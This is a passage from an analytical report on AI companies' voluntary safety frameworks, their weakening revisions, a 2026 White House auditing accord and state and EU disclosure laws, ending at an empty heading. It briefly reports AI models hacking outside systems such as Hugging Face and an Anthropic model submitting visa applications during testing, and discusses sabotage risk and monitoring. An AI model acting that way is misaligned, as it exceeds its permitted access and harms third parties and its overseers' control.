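Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version of that framework, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most thieves who don't work for a state.

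Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. If so, it runs a full set of tests on versions of the model without safety training, because a thief or a clever user might get around that training. The company must then show that the model is well below the threshold. If it can't, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Roughly once a year, the company pays an outsider to review whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were right, so in the terms used for food agreements, Anthropic still self-reports its results.

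### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments and what they published. According to METR's 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined the original sixteen.

| | Original 16 | Joined later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 10 | 2 | 12 |
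| Published something narrower | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Published nothing | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The four original signatories that published nothing were Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026, so the total seems not to have risen much since.

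Every company that signed promised to publish a framework, whether or not it had a frontier model. Some of those without a framework may still think they don't need one, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. IBM, for instance, could reasonably say it has no such model, but a company that expected never to build one had little reason to sign.

The deadline seems to have made companies publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Seven other original signatories published later, and Wildeford noted at the time, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that five of them (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) did so around the Paris summit. Five companies are unlikely to have picked the same few weeks by chance. This is better evidence of additionality than the Responsibility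 Deal's evaluators could find for most of its pledges, but it concerns only publication and doesn't show that any of the five companies then handled its models differently.

Coverage is a bigger problem. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among METR's twenty companies, so some of the world's strongest models would have been outside the agreement even if every signatory had complied fully.

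Companies that published a framework were still late with some documents. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself three months to revise it. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project, a watchdog, pointed out in May, and published the final version in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests. It had described that release as experimental, and it published a short model card about three weeks later. The Seoul text requires companies to report what their models can do but sets no deadline, so Google's delay was not clearly a breach.

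No penalty follows in either case, but Wildeford suggests that courts might eventually impose one. If people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for negligence, the court will often look at what similar companies do. A safeguard that most developers have promised to use could become the standard of reasonable care, even for a company that promised nothing. That would give companies a motive to keep up with their rivals, but if the leading companies all lower their safeguards, the standard may fall too.

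Wildeford also gives the example of Google, which dropped a promise and faced few consequences. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it withdrew that promise, citing competition and the geopolitical situation.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks since Seoul.

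| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release of a model above "medium" risk (December 2023) | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | A commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (May 2025) | "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommendations for the whole industry (February 2026) |

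OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies the new clause by arguing that a competitor's unsafe release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI's own safeguards would then prevent less harm. For example, blocking a terrorist's request in ChatGPT achieves little if the terrorist can get the same help from another company's model.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for using the clause. The company must confirm that the risk has changed, tell the public that it is lowering its requirements, judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than its rival's.

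The last condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the condition. A third company with a similar clause could then do the same, so the least careful developer would largely set the level for the others. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

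Fortune (2025) also described a second change as a weakening. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken suitable precautions. This comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenAI's 2023 ratings took safeguards into account, while "high" in the new version describes what a model can do before safeguards. A dangerous model with very good safeguards might have passed under either rule.

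OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion and manipulation as risks to assess before release. It said it would instead address them through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns, and by monitoring how people use the models. This is a weaker promise, because monitoring can find a problem only after people have started using the model.

The framework improved in other respects. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that the new version connects tests to safeguards more sensibly and puts much more emphasis on the risk that a model inside the company works against its developers. But the reviewer thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it mostly doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

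### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was better known. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, stated that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became too capable for its safety measures. The May 2025 version was more explicit. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was ready.

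The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, traced how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if any rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

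Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now mostly recommendations for the industry.

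The first reason Anthropic (2026) gave for the change is a version of the free-rider problem. If one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. Unlike a willing factory in Dawson and Segerson's model, a careful AI company can't make up for its rivals' behaviour, because its pause doesn't make their models safer.

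Anthropic also blamed governments for turning towards competitiveness and growth, when it had hoped they would step in as models became more dangerous. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. In the earlier invented example, a firm stops acting voluntarily when the chance of a threatened law falls from 50% to 30%. Anthropic's case is a little different, because it wanted its rivals to be regulated and gave up part of its promise when that didn't happen.

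Another reason was that Anthropic found it often couldn't determine from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is much harder than measuring the salt in a loaf of bread. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial had finished.

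Finally, Anthropic argued that it could not meet some of the future requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

These are serious reasons, but they don't all support dropping the promise. The problem with tests is a reason to write better thresholds. The difficulty of stopping foreign governments is a reason to pause, at least under the old policy, which was meant for cases where the company could not make a model safe. Only the argument about competitors directly supports carrying on without the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so nobody will now find out whether it would have kept its promise under pressure.

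### What replaced the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In the first case a delay would do it little harm, and in the second it would only be catching up on safety. It has no duty to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where pausing would harm it most.

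The company also took on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. It must also publish a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outsiders have to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

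Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest than to leave a promise in its policy that it won't fulfil. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to take very burdensome measures. The new reports at least let Anthropic admit that a risk is high without having to stop. But Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that others will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

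Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Williams and Freund accept part of this complaint, agreeing that many people had understood the pause to be binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

Whether the new policy breaks the Seoul promise is harder to decide, and no one has the job of ruling on it. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. But it allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company publicly explains why, and Anthropic did so at length.

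### Weaker promises and corrected ones

Companies' frameworks need revision because the first versions relied on guesses about models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, and readers can sort many of the revisions using the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
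| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests | Mostly a correction |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The relevant dangers depend little on theft by staff | Weaker |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Competitors might not pause | Weaker |
| April 2026 | An outside trust can ask for independent reviews of risk reports | None given | Stronger |
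| July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 staff, no longer to all staff with ordinary clearance | Some information is too sensitive | Weaker |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval after reviewing the policy's first year and finding four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model in some tests. Few companies in the Responsibility Deal were this frank. But Anthropic changed the policy to deal with three of the four shortfalls, and changed only its own practice to deal with the other. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it is also easier to meet.

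The timing of the May 2025 change makes it more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its definition of ASL-3 security in the same month it first put ASL-3 protections into effect. Its explanation, that somebody planning a biological attack is more likely to trick a public model than to bribe an engineer for a copy, is plausible. But a company that can't quite meet a standard has an obvious motive to decide that part of it was unnecessary, and outsiders can't tell whether that motive or the stated reason led to the change.

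Something similar happened with a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

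The practical loss was smaller than this suggests. Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and the new risk reports cover some of the same ground. But the company now has no duty to show that it has reduced this risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic revised the higher threshold twice more, in April and July 2026. It had meant the threshold to mark the point at which AI makes AI progress dramatically faster. Readers asked whether this meant that researchers became more productive or that models improved faster, and in April the company chose the second. Under the July version, the company won't consider the threshold crossed if AI tools are speeding up research but something else is slowing it down, so that models improve at a steady rate. These revisions make the rule clearer, but the July one also means that AI could be doing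 a great deal of the research before the rule applies.

OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a second document to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, and described the voluntary framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

The April 2026 revision also made clear that Anthropic could pause even when its policy didn't require it to. By July the company was saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

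On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (making a model reliably act as its developers intend) than it could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei adds that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

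Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. A model from Eli Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime.

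Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic would lose sales if it released its next model six weeks late, but the research that leads to later models might hardly slow down. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to make its weights much harder to steal, which Lifland's figure doesn't measure. If the company uses the six weeks that way, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows nothing down.

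Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated how much each waiting period would delay two milestones if companies applied it to every new model from now on.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
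| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the group campaigns for a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. By the group's estimates, though, the 14-day experiment would matter more than the training delay if Anthropic made the experiment permanent.

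Anthropic seems to have gone beyond its promises here, but the additionality is hard to judge. The public knows about the delay from Amodei's essay, and outsiders can't easily check when the company would otherwise have started training. They also can't tell how much of the extra security work it would have done anyway.

Companies may go further than they promised partly to recruit researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Amodei writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. The only evidence is Amodei's own account, but it is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety.

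Amodei doesn't expect this to be enough. In the essay, he asks for a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

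## The 2026 White House accord and the hiring of auditors

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised at the White House to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. The 2023 promises had included outside testing of models but not audits of the companies themselves. A company that breaks the new promise faces no penalty. The promise had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They have not settled what an auditor gets to see, what it publishes or when it must finish.

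METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. But when METR published its assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### The four layers

The one-page accord is formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI, following Trump's preferred term.

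Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". This is how they work, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the text:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems |
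| An internal team | Makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" |
| An independent committee of the board of directors | Receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes any problems |

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that AI models run on. Trump also signed the accord.

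Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments. No Chinese or European developer signed, although Zhipu of China and Mistral of France had done so in Seoul. The accord therefore covers most of the leading American developers, but has narrower coverage than the Seoul commitments.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The commission might therefore have to decide whether breaking a public safety promise counts as deception.

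The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The accord's four layers require a company to find and fix problems, but include no rule for when it must hold a model back.

### What prompted the accord

The accord followed a run of AI safety failures that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the most alarming yet. OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Several AI companies had also called for slower development, and Amodei was the most vocal advocate.

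On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from staff months before the hacking began. According to Duball's summary of the story, company emails showed executives asking for faster testing of a model, and the testing then went ahead without suitable security checks. The story came out too late to have prompted the accord, but it shows that an audit would need to cover how executives respond to staff warnings and whether testing has suitable security checks.

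An auditor can test a model, inspect the software that monitors it, or examine how managers make decisions. Testing a model would not have revealed that executives were ignoring their own staff. An auditor would have had to read internal messages or interview people to find that out. The accord's fourth layer might also have helped, because the teams that run the controls report to a board committee as well as to the executives who want the product released.

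### The deadlines

In the autumn the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Citing a State Department spokesman, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

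By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is a kind of threat, but it is as vague as British ministers' threat to use "alternative levers" against chocolate makers.

The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

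| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

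The deadlines are still voluntary, but they are an improvement. It is much easier to tell whether a company has an auditor on 1 January than whether it has kept the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information.

Some of the wording is still loose. Companies have to announce their roadmaps, but the list doesn't require them to name their auditors, and the board committee only has to "aim" to meet. The companies also left themselves just four weeks to hire an auditor, which is very little time to choose a firm, check it for conflicts of interest and negotiate access to secret material. Some had probably started looking already or, like Anthropic, had an outside reviewer whose contract they could extend.

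### What the auditor will do

Hiring an auditor is the easy part. Much of what will determine whether the audit is any good remains open:

| Question | What the accord and the deadlines settle |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company hires it, so presumably the company does both |
| Who is qualified to do the work? | Not defined |
| What does "independent" mean? | Not defined |
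| What does the auditor check? | Whether the controls are "operating as intended" |
| What can the auditor see? | Not stated |
| Who receives the findings? | A committee of the company's own board |
| What does the public see? | Not stated |
| When must the audit end? | No date |

The phrase "operating as intended" lets the company set the standard for its own audit. If a company plans to check 1% of its models' working sessions for signs of hacking, and does so, an auditor would have to conclude that the control was operating as intended, even though the company was not checking the other 99%. For the audit to be useful, the auditor also has to judge whether the control is good enough.

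Auditors need a standard to check a company against, but companies must hire their auditors by the end of December and don't need minimum internal standards until the end of January. For the first month, an auditor may have little to use except the company's roadmap.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity is open to question if it evaluates controls it helped to design. A very similar problem would arise if the auditor helped write the standards, which is an obvious temptation. Desai also describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a narrow set of risks and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a judgement on the whole system. Two developers could keep the same promise in the accord with audits of very different quality.

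Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so strict rules about who qualifies would probably bring it business. But the gaps are plain from the accord itself, and most of Desai's remedies are ordinary practice in other auditing. Desai proposes that auditors disclose their commercial ties to a company before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods, have someone else review their work, and state in their reports what they did not examine.

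The problem of developers paying their own auditors is harder to fix. A developer that dislikes a finding can hire a different auditor the next year, and auditors know this. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the accounting profession has built rules over decades to limit the conflict of interest. AI auditing has few such rules so far, and probably few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Many of those people have probably worked for one of the developers or want to.

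People who can tell whether a model is able to plan a cyberattack may not know how to examine a company's records, and accountants may not understand the model. Desai thinks a good audit needs both kinds of expertise. The professional body for American accountants has announced a joint service with AIUC, a certifier of AI systems, that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

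Repeating the audits matters because models change quickly. A report completed in the autumn of 2027 on the models of January 2027 might describe products that the company no longer sells. With no deadline for finishing the first audit, a company could technically keep its promise for a year or more without its board or the public learning anything.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows some of what an outsider can do with inside access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and test of success), the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping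 with the research.

How fast models improve matters for safety because testing takes time. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month audit has to cover as much change as a year-long one did before.

In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic writes these reports itself, much as food companies wrote their own progress reports for the Responsibility Deal. It may not have meant to mislead anyone, since its staff may have measured progress differently or the evidence may have become clearer after August. But readers who had only the company's report would have misunderstood one of the most important things in it.

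Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without it.

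The weakness of METR's assessment is that the public has to take METR's word for what much of the evidence showed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That fear is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research at one company would be useful to its rivals, but a company could also give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

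That is still much better than taking Anthropic's word, but it isn't full verification, because Anthropic controlled the evidence. The researchers who checked American food companies' calorie pledge could buy checkout records from Nielsen without asking the companies' permission. Nobody sells records of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, so outsiders see only what the company agrees to show them.

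Two weeks earlier, Aswad (2026) had asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. METR's two reviews suggest that it can create some. But they cover only one of the six signatories, and that company had chosen to let an outsider review it. The companies with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to do that, and the accord doesn't clearly require them to. METR also studied the pace of progress, not whether Anthropic's safety controls work, which the accord's auditors are supposed to assess.

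### Who writes the standards

Auditors may need standards to audit against. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. These meetings are the closest thing in the accord to an industry standards body, and they include no one from outside the industry. Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

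Involving the companies makes sense because they know more about their models than anyone else. A common standard would also stop each company from choosing its own, as each does with the thresholds in its safety framework. If the standard required every auditor to answer the same questions about the same controls, customers could compare audits and tell which developer had done better.

Companies may agree to a standard that requires only what the least careful of them already does. The Responsibility Deal's calorie pledge lost its requirement to report numbers after businesses saw the draft. An AI standard could be weakened in a similar way, for example by replacing a requirement to test every new model with a requirement to describe the company's approach to testing. Desai wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications for auditors and rules on conflicts of interest. This would help,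 but the companies would then be deciding who was fit to audit them.

Desai points out that the standards could also be too expensive for smaller developers, which may not be able to afford an audit designed for Google. That would leave part of the market unaudited, and large companies might not mind a standard that their smaller competitors couldn't meet.

### Supporters and critics

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute,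 calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The companies were more cautious than Sacks. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. The text also leaves room for a law, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the whole approach. Duball quotes Pascal as saying that "the only way" to reduce the harm from AI is through legal liability, regulation and changing the race between developers. Pascal argues that the race drives developers to make unsafe decisions that harm the public. An audit doesn't remove that pressure, because a developer whose auditor finds a serious problem still has to choose between fixing it and releasing its model before a rival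 does.

Pascal's claim may be too sweeping, because publicity and customers can also influence a company. Desai expects businesses to use audit reports when they decide whose AI to buy. A developer with a bad report could then lose sales, but only if customers see the report.

The accord does not fit well with the theory that companies make promises to avoid a law. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and the bills in Congress have stalled, so the threat of a law was weak. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a weak threat leads to an agreement that requires little. The accord's lack of a rule on when to hold back an AI model fits that result, but its promise of an outside audit does not. The Biden administration did not get that promise in 2023, even though it was saying it would pursue legislation.

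The most likely explanation is that the companies had other reasons to promise an audit. The hacking incidents had embarrassed them, and OpenAI was facing a class action over the Hugging Face breach. A company that wants to reassure customers, investors or a judge can point to an independent auditor. An audit also costs little for companies of this size. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding the week it signed.

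Lawsuits could eventually give the accord some of the force that the government did not give it. If courts judge a developer partly by what similar companies do, as Wildeford suggested about the Seoul commitments, they may see a developer without an outside auditor as careless. That could apply to Microsoft and Amazon even though they signed nothing in September.

Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection, even though he had just signed a document in which six companies promised to arrange something close to it. He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex.

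### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, several developers also agreed to ten principles for responsible AI development. The principles began with a meeting that King Charles hosted two months earlier at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on UK-US relations, drafted the principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

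The principles promote "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. It would be hard to show that a company had broken such a general promise. Microsoft signed these principles but is not among the companies that have promised to hire an auditor. It may have objected to the audit, or the White House may not have asked it to make that promise.

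## Laws that make AI safety disclosures compulsory

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's very similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has had broader rules since August 2025. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine in California, whereas nobody could punish a breach of the Seoul commitments.

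Both states let companies decide most of what they promise, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the California law, and OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the UK government wants international principles first.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators left out a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They also dropped a plan to let the state's attorney general write detailed rules.

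California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its main duties apply only to developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each of these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors.

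When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. It may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

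Companies can still weaken their frameworks. A company that changes its framework significantly has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It could arguably relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and tell the public at the end of the month, although the attorney general might argue that the published version was still binding.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California require nearly identical frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and the California text lacks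 those two words.

New York is also creating an office to administer the law, with power to write further rules and to charge developers for its costs. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its owners and a contact.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
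| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Generally over 10²⁵ calculations |
| Minimum revenue for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the safety chapter of the EU code |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
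| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine, but a company is unlikely to hold back a model to avoid a $1 million fine.

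### The EU's rules and who refused the code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Either threshold could miss a dangerous model, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The European Commission can also classify models below the EU threshold as posing a systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

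The AI Act also imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has promised, so they bind even a developer with a vague framework. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

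Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. So did Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

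The public may learn less from the European rules than from California's, because most of the documents go to the AI Office, and companies only have to publish summaries when these would help to assess or reduce a risk. But the Commission can demand further documents and evaluate a model itself, which neither state law provides for. The Commission has only been able to fine these developers since August 2026, so it has had little time to do so.

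### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

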